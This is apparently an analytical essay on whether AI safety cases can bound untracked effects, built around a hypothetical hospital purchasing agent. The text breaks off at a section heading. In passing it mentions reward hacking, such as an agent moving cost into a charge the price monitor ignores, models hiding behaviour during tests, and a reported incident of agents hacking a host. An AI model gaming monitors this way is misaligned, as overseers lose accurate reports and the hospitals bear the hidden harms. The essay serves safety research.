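# Whether a safety case can bound the effects of an AI system that acts across many domains

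## What a safety case is and what it assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before a major decision such as whether to put the system into service. The developer drafts the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator then considers it. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to adapt the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

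Safety cases are an awkward fit for AI agents, which carry out tasks by sending emails, running programs or placing orders, where a chatbot would only answer. Engineers can list with some confidence the ways a lift could hurt someone, because it only goes up and down a shaft. A general-purpose agent acts in many domains, areas of activity that each have their own dangers, measurements and responsible people, and it can have effects where nobody has listed a danger or measured anything. Whether a safety case can still put a justified upper limit on those effects depends largely on what goes into the case.

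### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objective is what the developer has to show, and it must concern an outcome. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, not just that the design follows a standard or that they ran the best tests available. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

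The top claim of a safety case states the objective as something that is either true or false, and smaller claims support it. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the smaller claims to the larger one. Evidence, such as test results, inspection records and analyses, supports the lowest claims. The operating context, which Buhl and colleagues call scope but is more often called by the former name, is the set of conditions, users, tasks and surroundings for which the developer makes the claim. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and the case has to identify hazards and show that they are controlled. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument.

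For an imaginary office lift the whole thing might look like this:

- Top claim: the lift is acceptably safe for carrying people in this building.
  - Context: at most eight passengers, and an inspection every six months.
  - Hazard: the car can fall down the shaft.
  - Argument: the car falls only if the cables part and the emergency brake also fails to grip, so it is enough to show that the two failures almost never happen together.
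    - Claim: the cables hold. Evidence: load tests.
    - Claim: if they part anyway, the brake grips. Evidence: drop tests.
  - Defeater: the drop tests used clean rails, and the rails in this building are greasy.

The greasy rails remove the engineers' reason for believing that the brake will hold, although they do not prove that it will slip. The engineers must now either test the brake on greasy rails or clean the rails. A different objection is that lifts have doors, and doors can crush people. Even if every claim about the cables and brakes is true, "the lift is safe" does not follow from "the car will not fall", and more drop tests will not change that.

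People tend to skip the argument because the evidence seems to make it unnecessary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework for AI systems that puts evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to connect them. A reader of such a case learns that the system did badly on some hacking tests, but has to work out why that means it poses no risk.

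Safety engineers start work well before anyone writes an argument. They identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each, decide what level of risk is acceptable and document all of it, as Feakins and colleagues describe. The controls, monitors and evidence are all based on the list of hazards from the first step. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes an even earlier step, in which the engineers draw a system boundary. The parts of the world inside it, usually those the designer controls, count as the system, and everything else is environment. If the boundary is too small, it leaves out things the engineers are responsible for, and some risks never enter the argument. If it is too large, they have to answer for risks they can't control. They then limit the claim to particular environmental conditions, and usually to intended use, which excludes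 deliberate attack.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt the safety case, in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for each product. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its whole system, and the safety case spread as the alternative. It came into use in defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise building safety and the manufacture of cars that rely on machine learning.

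Many industries use safety cases, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they reduce harm, and note that such evidence is hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics reply that an adequate case is very difficult to write or review, so a bad one gives false assurance. Safety engineers call a case written to rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety".

Two 2024 papers applied the idea to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues described a safety case as a reasoned account of why a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an imaginary developer that offers a model to anyone with a free online account. The developer defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It argues that the model could not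 cause such an event even if it tried, because tests show that it lacks the capabilities experts have identified as dangerous. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case of this kind would be sound, even for near-term systems.

The sketch covers only catastrophes, because company safety policies did at the time. Its operating context is more or less anything a member of the public might ask for, and people disagree about whether something that broad still counts as a context. The developer Anthropic states a similar ambition in its own sketches. It considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably out of reach, but wants the argument to be clear enough to check and, ideally, to end in a justified upper bound on the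 probability of catastrophe.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that this work uses the name "safety case" but omits much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one step among many. They argue that the AI cases mostly rest on the developer having looked for problems at release and found none. They also argue that the reason for trusting safety cases in AI is their record in other industries, and that this record doesn't support the AI cases if developers use none of the same techniques. This seems right, though it is a reason to improve AI safety cases rather than to stop making them.

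On 28 September 2026, about two months after its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In them, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards what works. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

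Some of the guidelines would be familiar to a safety engineer. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for gaps in the case, and that the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer holds a veto. If someone finds a defeater, a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. Monitors should catch as many instances as possible of the known types of misbehaviour, but this requirement doesn't cover types that nobody has identified yet.

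The guidelines cover only training, not models that OpenAI's staff or customers use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so an agent working in a hospital falls outside them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is broader. It lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments). After release, it relies more on alignment, the model's disposition to act as people intend, and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI can also now halt the output of its research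 workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the same account, but a person or system must first give that instruction.

By the end of November OpenAI was proposing that the whole industry work this way. Under its proposal, reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold depends on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. On the same day Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued against letting safety cases set the speed of AI development. He writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors will rely on unprincipled judgement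 under heavy commercial pressure, and companies will carry on as before with a stamp of approval. OpenAI concedes part of his premise by using the word "aspirational". They disagree about what to do in the meantime, and Westover would restrict AI research directly while a science of risk assessment matures.

### A purchasing agent for 20 hospitals

Nearly all of this debate is about catastrophe. The difficulty with effects that nobody tracks shows up just as well in something duller.

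Suppose a group of 20 hospitals puts an AI agent in charge of buying supplies. The agent can email suppliers, place orders and change contracts. Three monitors watch its work, one for price, one for delivery time and one for fraud. The group's safety team writes a short case:

- Context: the agent buys supplies for the 20 hospitals of this group, by email, order and contract, and does nothing else.
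- Top claim: the agent is acceptably safe for this use.
- Claim 1, for the hazard that the group overpays and has less to spend on care: the agent does not pay well above the market. Evidence: the price monitor checks every order, and in trials it reported the overpriced orders that testers had planted.
- Claim 2, for the hazard that a ward runs out: supplies arrive when the wards need them. Evidence: delivery records from the trial, and the delivery monitor since.
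- Claim 3, for the hazard that a supplier cheats the group, or uses the agent to do so: staff learn of suspicious orders in time to cancel them. Evidence: staged frauds that the fraud monitor reported.
- Argument: the agent could do serious harm through price, delay or fraud; the team has each of these under control; so the agent is acceptably safe.
- *Assumption: price, delay and fraud are the only ways in which the agent's purchasing can do serious harm.*

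The safety case is reasonable, and better than many companies would produce. The agent then finds a supplier that sells one product for 4% less and moves most of the hospital group's orders for that product to it. The price monitor records a saving, deliveries come on time, and there is no fraud to report. Months later, hospitals outside the group face a shortage of the product, and staff on the group's own wards have changed how they work.

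Claims 1, 2 and 3 are all still true. A reviewer who rechecked the evidence line by line would find nothing wrong with it, and each month of clean monitor reports would have made the case look stronger. As with the lift doors, the events break an assumption that the argument rests on. It is the one in italics, and the team offered no evidence for it.

The order might have caused the shortage. Perhaps the old supplier lost its largest customer and stopped making the product, leaving the hospitals that still relied on it with no other source. Perhaps the new supplier served the big contract first and made small buyers wait. Or the agent may have had nothing to do with it, for example if a factory flooded. The outside hospitals know their shelves are empty, but they have no reason to connect this with a purchasing decision somewhere else, and the group that made the decision does not measure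 other hospitals' stock. On the wards, nobody measured the change at all. The cheaper product may come in bigger packs, so nurses keep a private stock by the beds, or it may take longer to open. The change could be harmless, or even an improvement. It could also weaken the evidence for Claim 2, if the delivery times that were good enough in the trial were good enough only for wards that worked in the old way.

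In Long's terms, the shortage lies outside the system boundary, while any sensible boundary would include the wards, so redrawing the boundary does not deal with both. Extending it to every hospital that shares a supplier would make the group responsible for a market it does not run.

An experienced buyer will object, fairly, that the hazard list is poor, because everyone in purchasing knows the danger of depending on one supplier. The team should add a fourth monitor for it. But that monitor would measure the group's exposure, not its neighbours', and would not cover how nurses store boxes. The safety case would still have to assume that its list, now of four hazards, is complete.

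The newer practices help only partly here. An argument from inability, like the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, doesn't work because the agent is able to place orders. Revising the case during operation, as safety engineers expect, depends on somebody noticing that it needs revising, and the three monitors don't show that it does. OpenAI's written dissent may help most, since a colleague from another team could well have asked what happens to everyone else who buys this product. It is less certain that anyone would also have asked about the boxes, and a team cannot easily show that its dissenters have no questions left.

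The safety team can support many claims about price, delivery and fraud with evidence. It is still unclear what the team can claim about effects that its three monitors don't cover.

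## What it means to bound an effect

Before the safety team can limit the agent's part in the shortage, it has to work out how large that part is. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. A new arithmetic course has an effect on a pupil's test score only by comparison with another course, or with no course. If Y is the score, t the new course and c the old one, the effect on pupil u is

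$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

The effect of a new course on a pupil's score is the score the pupil would get after the new course minus the score the same pupil would get after the old one. Nobody can observe both scores, because the pupil takes only one course that year, so any figure for an effect is partly an inference.

An effect of an AI system is likewise the difference between what happens when the system acts and what would have happened under a stated baseline. Someone has to choose the baseline, which is an alternative course of events, such as the system doing nothing.

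### One order, three baselines

Suppose that the old supplier closed a production line after it lost the hospital group's orders, and that the new supplier had nothing to spare. Hospitals outside the group went without the product for 30 days. The group now pays £96 a box instead of £100. Suppose also, as nobody really could, that the team knows what would have happened otherwise:

| Baseline | What would have happened | Effect on the group's costs | Effect on other hospitals |
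|---|---|---|---|
| No purchasing | The group buys nothing. The old supplier still closes the line, but the new one has boxes to spare, and other hospitals go without for 10 days while they switch. | £96 more for each box | 20 more days of shortage |
| The previous human buyer | She stays with the old supplier at £100 a box, and there is no shortage. | £4 less for each box | 30 more days of shortage |
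| A rival's software | It finds the same cheap supplier and places the same orders. | None | None |

The agent placed the same order in all three rows. If the group says the agent saved £4 a box, it is comparing the agent with the human buyer. If it then answers complaints about the shortage by saying that any modern software would have done the same, it has switched to comparing the agent with other software, and by that comparison the agent caused neither the shortage nor the saving. The human buyer seems the right baseline here because the group was deciding whether to replace her.

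AI researchers often use a baseline something like no purchasing, strange as that would be for a hospital. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines for agents in small simulated worlds. The simplest is the state of the world when the agent started. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for the missing sushi even if it never touched the belt. Likewise, the purchasing agent would be penalized for every factory that flooded after it was switched on.

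Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted avoids this. Another option is to leave out only the agent's latest action, but that can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls and breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the comparison misses the break. Likewise, everyone's shelves are still full the day after the agent moves its orders. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare how the two situations would unfold, which requires prediction.

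AI developers face the same choice when they measure "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. As of October 2025, at least six companies' safety policies referred to the competitor baseline. The companies reason that if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, strict protections on their own model may do little for the world. Williams and colleagues reply that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that small increases in risk accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly warns that if a baseline includes the riskiest models already available,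 each new model can look only slightly worse than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Comparing with a world without AI avoids that drift, but it does not suit every risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then adds what the models contribute. This works for cyberattacks, which people carried out long before AI, but less well for losing control of an AI system, which has no earlier record to start from.

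### Four claims that "bounded" can mean

A bound is a justified upper limit on the size or probability of a stated class of effects over a stated period. People use the word "bounded" for at least four different claims about a system:

1. A limit on what the system may do. The agent can place at most 100 orders a week, none above £50,000.
2. A limit on one named variable. The group never pays more than 2% above the market price.
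3. A limit on the probability of one named harm. The chance that the agent causes a ward to run out of the product is below one in 1,000 a year.
4. A limit on all effects, whether or not anyone has named them.

The limit on all effects is the strongest. If it holds on a scale that can somehow compare pounds with empty shelves and nurses' time, and benefits don't cancel harms in the total, then no single effect can exceed it. It therefore also limits the agent's contribution to any variable or harm that someone might name later. It covers only what the agent adds, so a ward could still run out of supplies because a lorry crashed.

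Limits on an agent's actions come close to bounding all its effects only if they stop it from acting at all. An agent that can do nothing has no effect compared with one that is switched off, but it has a large effect compared with a human buyer, because nobody is ordering supplies. If the agent can act, limiting its actions bounds a particular variable only if somebody knows how the actions affect that variable. An agent limited to a hundred orders a week, each of at most £50,000, cannot spend more than £5 million a week, but a single £50,000 order might be enough to close a supplier's production line.

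A limit on a variable can imply a limit on a harm if the variable measures how close the harm is. If every ward always has at least three days' stock, no ward runs out. But a limit on the harm does not imply a limit on the variable, since wards could get down to their last box every Friday and never run out.

The team can also add together its limits on named harms. If price, delay and fraud each have at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm this year, the chance that at least one of them does is at most three in 1,000, even if they share causes. But the sum covers only the harms on the list, however many the team adds. To turn it into a limit on all effects, the team needs the assumption, from its safety case, that the list is complete.

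Safety cases usually make claims about named variables and named harms, and support those claims with limits on actions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples of numerical risk limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Frontier AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they must add protections. These thresholds are defined by what a model could do and don't specify how likely the harm is.

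Developers' lists of harms are also short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the companies' policies concentrate on categories such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. Only Meta committed to scanning for new kinds of risk after release.

A developer can widen the claim by naming an outcome without specifying how it might come about. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does this for mass deaths, so in principle it covers causes that nobody has imagined. But the tests it uses are only for capabilities that experts have named, so the safety case still depends on a list, in this case of capabilities.

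The period matters as much as the list. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time, and notes that this magnitude can change with the data, computing resources, model or conditions of use. A bound set for an agent buying gloves over one year does not apply to the same agent buying ventilators.

### Three kinds of untracked effect

An effect is untracked if no monitor in use measures it, or if somebody measures it but does not trace it to the system. The purchasing agent has produced three kinds of untracked effects.

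Some effects people recognise but don't measure, such as the group's dependence on one supplier.

In other cases the measurements exist, but nobody connects them with the system. The outside hospitals hold the stock records and the group holds the order records, so each has only half the records needed to attribute the shortage to the system.

The hardest effects to track are in a variable nobody has thought of, such as where nurses keep the boxes, because the team doesn't know what to monitor. Once someone asks about the boxes, the effect becomes one that people recognise but don't yet measure. So a team can give examples of its past blind spots or other people's, but not of its own current ones.

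The agent may also have foreseen an effect. Suppose its working notes from before the order include the line "old supplier will probably stop production". The agent then predicted a step towards the shortage, even if no member of staff read the notes, and a reviewer could in principle find that prediction. But suppose the notes contain nothing about how nurses store boxes, and no nurse, manager or supplier had considered it either. That effect was unrepresented, meaning that neither the agent nor any person had predicted it. Questioning the agent and the staff would not have revealed it. The team could discover it only afterwards, if it affected something that someone was monitoring.

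This distinction is independent of the three kinds. If the agent's notes had compared the size of the new packs with that of the ward cupboards, the boxes would be an effect that the system predicted in a variable no person had thought of. The buyers already know about the danger of depending on one supplier without the agent's help.

Untracked effects overlap with several more familiar ideas, including side effects, which are effects the task doesn't call for. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette, where the breaking is part of the task. A side effect can still be tracked, for example if a camera records the vase, and an intended effect is untracked if nobody checks how the omelette turned out.

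Economists call a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction an externality. The outside hospitals' shortage is an externality, but the effect on the nurses is not, because they work for the group that made the purchase. A factory's pollution is still an externality when it is fully measured. Misuse means that a person uses the system to do harm, and the group already has a fraud monitor for part of that. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so misuse can go untracked too. An accident usually involves something going wrong, but in the hospital example the agent, the monitors and the deliveries all worked. Some untracked effects are also good; for example, the nurses may prefer the new boxes.

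### Hard cases

The manager of the old supplier decided to close the production line when she could have looked for other customers. Does the closure still count as an effect of the agent?

The closure depends on the agent's order if the order made a difference to her decision. The philosopher David Lewis held that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. Where chance is involved, he asked whether the event would have been much less likely without the cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. If losing the orders raised the chance of closure from 5% to 60%, the closure depends on the agent's order, even though a person made the choice. Courts sometimes treat a later person's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, but they use causation to attribute responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia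 of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes. A safety case can leave responsibility to the courts, but it must still include effects that pass through other people's decisions, because a purchasing agent does nearly everything by getting people to agree to things.

The closure might also matter ten years later, if an epidemic arrives and the region has no factory. A one-year bound does not cover this, and a ten-year bound needs a ten-year baseline, during which the human buyer might have retired or changed suppliers herself. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a deeper problem in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*. They examine the view that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They argue that if physics is chancy, the standard approach to what would have happened makes the value of any event for a person indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful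 to highly beneficial. Avoiding this requires a theory that allows us to ignore atypical scenarios. Safety engineers do something similar whenever they state a period and accept a small probability of being wrong. This seems reasonable for a purchasing contract, but it means that even a good bound does not cover the remote future.

A harm that would have happened anyway is harder to handle. Two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire only because the first shoots. Without the first shot the dictator would still have died, yet the first assassin obviously killed him. Lewis dealt with this by following the chain of events from the trigger to the bullet to the death. A similar chain runs from the agent's order to the lost contract, the closed line and the empty shelves. So the agent can cause the shortage even though its effect is zero when measured against the rival's software.

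Philosophers disagree about whether comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened gives the right answer in such cases. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman defends a version of this comparison that he thinks does. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm with a causal model and compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing. If the default is that hospitals have what they need, the shortage is a harm no matter what the rival's software would have done.

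Marginal risk raises the same puzzle. Suppose three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The total chance is 99.2%. If any one company stopped, it would fall to 96%, so each can truthfully report that it adds about three percentage points. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The three-point figure correctly measures what one company would achieve by stopping alone, but a regulator deciding whether to stop all three needs the total.

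In the last case some people gain and others lose. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments that both leave 80% alive. Out of 100 patients, one treatment saves 30 who would have died and harms nobody. The other saves 40 but kills 10 who would have lived. The net effect of each is 30 lives saved. The paper proves that the expected net effect equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, each measured against a chosen default action. A limit on the net effect alone therefore doesn't limit the harm.

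The hospital group may spend its savings on another nurse while operations at the hospitals next door are postponed. On a net measure, the agent could do any amount of harm to those outside hospitals as long as the group gained as much. Doctors weigh the two treatments for the same patient, who can refuse, but nobody asked the patients at the outside hospitals whether they accepted the delay.

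## Operating context, and combining cases from separate domains

The hospital group's safety case opens with a line about the operating context. The safety team's list of hazards and most of the evidence depend on that line. People who work on automated vehicles have the most practice at writing such lines, and they call the operating context an operational design domain (ODD).

### Operational design domains

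An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a developer has designed an automated system to work. For a vehicle, these include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A developer might restrict a self-driving lorry to one motorway, in daylight and without snow, at no more than 90 km/h. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that a vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm.

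Engineers need the ODD before they can look for hazards, because most hazards come from the surroundings. On the motorway they must consider stationary traffic round a bend, but they can mostly ignore children running out between parked cars. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

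The vehicle must also be able to detect when it leaves its ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers have to assure this detection too, since the vehicle should disengage when it leaves its permitted conditions. A lorry that meets snow can pull over, but it is less obvious what the purchasing agent should do when it reaches the limits of its context, because wards run out of supplies if it stops ordering.

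In aviation, at least, the deadly mistakes have been made at this early stage. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute accidents of modern aircraft to faulty safety requirements, and none to a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. Often, engineers had misdescribed the environment or missed a hazard. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had dealt with what would happen if a single sensor gave a false reading.

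An ODD limits where a system operates but does little to limit where its effects occur. For a car, those places are nearly the same, because the main danger is a collision, which happens where the car is. The purchasing agent stayed within its operating context when it sent emails, placed orders and changed contracts, but the shortage occurred in hospitals that the context line doesn't include.

### Whether a general-purpose system can be safe

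Critics of general-purpose AI have turned the dependence on context into an argument:

1. Safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, because that is where the hazards are.
2. People can use a general-purpose system in almost any surroundings.
3. So it is meaningless to claim that a general-purpose system is safe without specifying the surroundings.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that reliability does not determine whether a system is safe. Accurate face recognition helps a malicious user persecute people, while a wrong weather forecast rarely endangers an aircraft, because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts had defined safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He says this definition describes the reliability of a model.

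Dobbe also borrows the idea of the "curse of flexibility" from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The strength of steel limits what anyone can build with it, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should and should not do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he prefers simpler models that engineers can analyse.

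Aviation practice supports his first premise. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of these. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the early steps of safety engineering, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, are difficult to carry out for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. They leave those steps to whoever builds the application.

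Even so, the conclusion is too strong. "Nobody can use this model to build a weapon, wherever they are" is a meaningful claim about all surroundings at once, and a developer could support it if the model lacked the necessary skills. But such claims quickly become hard to support as the number of uses grows. One standard in the car industry allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which car it will go into. One co-author on the paper by McDermid and colleagues advised on an electric motor of this kind. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Those few layouts already made the analysis harder than it would have been for one known car, and a language model has many more possible uses than the motor had layouts.

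Dobbe's remedy wouldn't have prevented the shortage either. The purchasing agent has one job and a clear context, as he recommends. But it also writes to people in ordinary language, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that this ability tends to involve an AI system in its social surroundings more deeply than its designers expect. A simpler program that could only reorder from approved suppliers would have caused less trouble, but it wouldn't have found the 4% saving.

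### Narrower domains

Khlaaf agrees that the lack of an ODD makes general-purpose models impossible to assess, and proposes to give them one. She argues that assessors should not begin by trying to assess a model for every conceivable task, just as nobody in aviation assesses a "generic" vehicle. Her ODD has five kinds of entry: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the organisation's assets. For each intended use, assessors carry out a separate assessment, working through combinations of these entries and recording what could go wrong. One of her sample hazards is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data didn't properly represent darker skin.

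If the hospital's safety team worked through these entries, it might treat nurses as end users and ask whether the new product suits them. Khlaaf's list covers people who own, train, use or oversee the system and people whose data it handles. None of these roles fits patients at other hospitals. She invites organisations to add categories, so the team could add one for bystanders if it thought of them.

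At the University of York, McDermid and colleagues divide the work in two. "Upstream" safety is what the developers of a general model do, such as testing its capabilities and adding safeguards, with no particular use in mind. "Downstream" safety is the traditional analysis of one system in its context. They hope that upstream testing can supply downstream engineers with a list of the ways in which models tend to go wrong. One of these is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Engineers at the hospital group would then ask what reward hacking might look like in a purchasing department. (Perhaps the agent gets suppliers to move part of the price into a delivery charge that the price monitor ignores.)

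The York group also proposes fitting everything into one safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds the case from modules; BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top-level argument is about ethics. It rests on arguments about one or more systems in their settings, which rest in turn on arguments about the AI models inside those systems. For each system, the developer has to argue that it is safe inside its defined operating context and remains safe outside it.

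This gives a sensible answer to Dobbe. Habli and colleagues accept that safety depends on context, but they think some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context. They say developers should show with high confidence that a model doesn't do such things, but shouldn't call it "safe" until they know what it is for. That leaves downstream engineers a lot to do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that companies already put general-purpose AI into clinical assistants and self-driving cars, and that it can be too complex for methods that assume a well-defined context.

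The ethics module is the most useful one for the outside hospitals. One of its claims is that nobody has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risks without receiving any benefit. The outside hospitals were in that position, so a reviewer could have rejected the purchasing case on this ground, but only with a list of affected people that included them.

Bloomfield and Rushby use much smaller domains. They doubt that anyone can currently assure an AI component to the level that critical systems require, so they surround it with guards, which are simpler components that can override it. A single guard for all conditions tends to be crude, and a car that brakes hard at every false alarm is unpleasant and possibly dangerous. They therefore suggest several guards, each for its own small domain, or "micro-ODD". In traffic, a forward-looking radar and emergency braking may be enough.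 On a highway, cameras with a longer range and software that contains no AI could slow the car earlier. Another simple component detects which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard. The safety claim then depends on parts that engineers can assure by conventional methods.

The hospital group could build a guard of this kind for its own stock. It would block any change of supplier that left a ward with less than three days' supply, and it could be very simple because stock levels are numbers in a database. A guard against closing a supplier's production line would have to account for how much the supplier depends on the group's orders, which the supplier may not want to reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby concede a similar problem with cars, where it is hard to build a guard that perceives other vehicles without using AI. Where the guard can measure the relevant effect, their method supports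 a much stronger claim than the others do.

### One safety case for each domain

Khlaaf, the York group and Bloomfield and Rushby all end up arguing for safety one use at a time, so an agent with many uses would need many safety cases. Suppose the hospital group, pleased with its savings, gives the agent more to do, such as theatre schedules, ward rosters, transport and heating, until the agent works in 20 domains. People who know each domain write a case for it, and all 20 cases are sound. Together, these cases still don't establish that the agent is safe.

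Computer scientists met a version of this problem in the early 1980s, with programs that run at the same time and share data. Their solution, assume-guarantee reasoning, pairs each program with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. To combine two programs, someone has to show that one keeps the other's assumption true:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle G\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G\rangle}$$

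The premises above the bar are that program M₁ guarantees G whenever A is true, and that program M₂ makes A true without any assumption of its own. The conclusion below the bar is that the two programs running together guarantee G.

Safety cases have the same form, with the context and assumptions in place of A and the top claim in place of G. Two of the hospital group's cases might look like this:

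| Case | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Wards take supplies from the storeroom as they did in the trial | Supplies arrive when wards need them |
| Ward care | The product comes in boxes that fit the bedside trolleys | Patients get the product promptly, and wards take supplies from the storeroom as they did in the trial |

The agent now moves its orders to the cheaper supplier, whose boxes are too big for the trolleys. The purchasing case doesn't cover box size, so the purchasing team sees no problem. But the ward case's assumption is now false, so its guarantee no longer holds. Nurses start to keep their own stock by the beds. The wards no longer take supplies as they did in the trial, which makes the purchasing case's assumption false as well. Patients may be all right, but the group no longer has an argument that they will be, and neither team knows this.

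The group can repair this with a rule that the agent must ask the wards before changing the size of a box. Purchasing would then guarantee what ward care assumes, and ward care would guarantee what purchasing assumes. Computer scientists allow this apparently circular reasoning only if, roughly, both guarantees hold at the start and each lasts at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. For example, if the wards have behaved normally up to today, supplies arrive tomorrow. Under these conditions, neither guarantee can be the first to fail.

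With programs, this can amount to a proof, because two programs affect each other only through the data and hardware they share, and a programmer can often list these. Nobody has a complete list of the ways hospital departments affect each other, which include staff, money, cupboards, habits and gossip. The hospitals outside the group also make plans that assume the old supplier will keep selling to them. The group has never seen those plans and has no particular right to see them.

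### How many interactions there are

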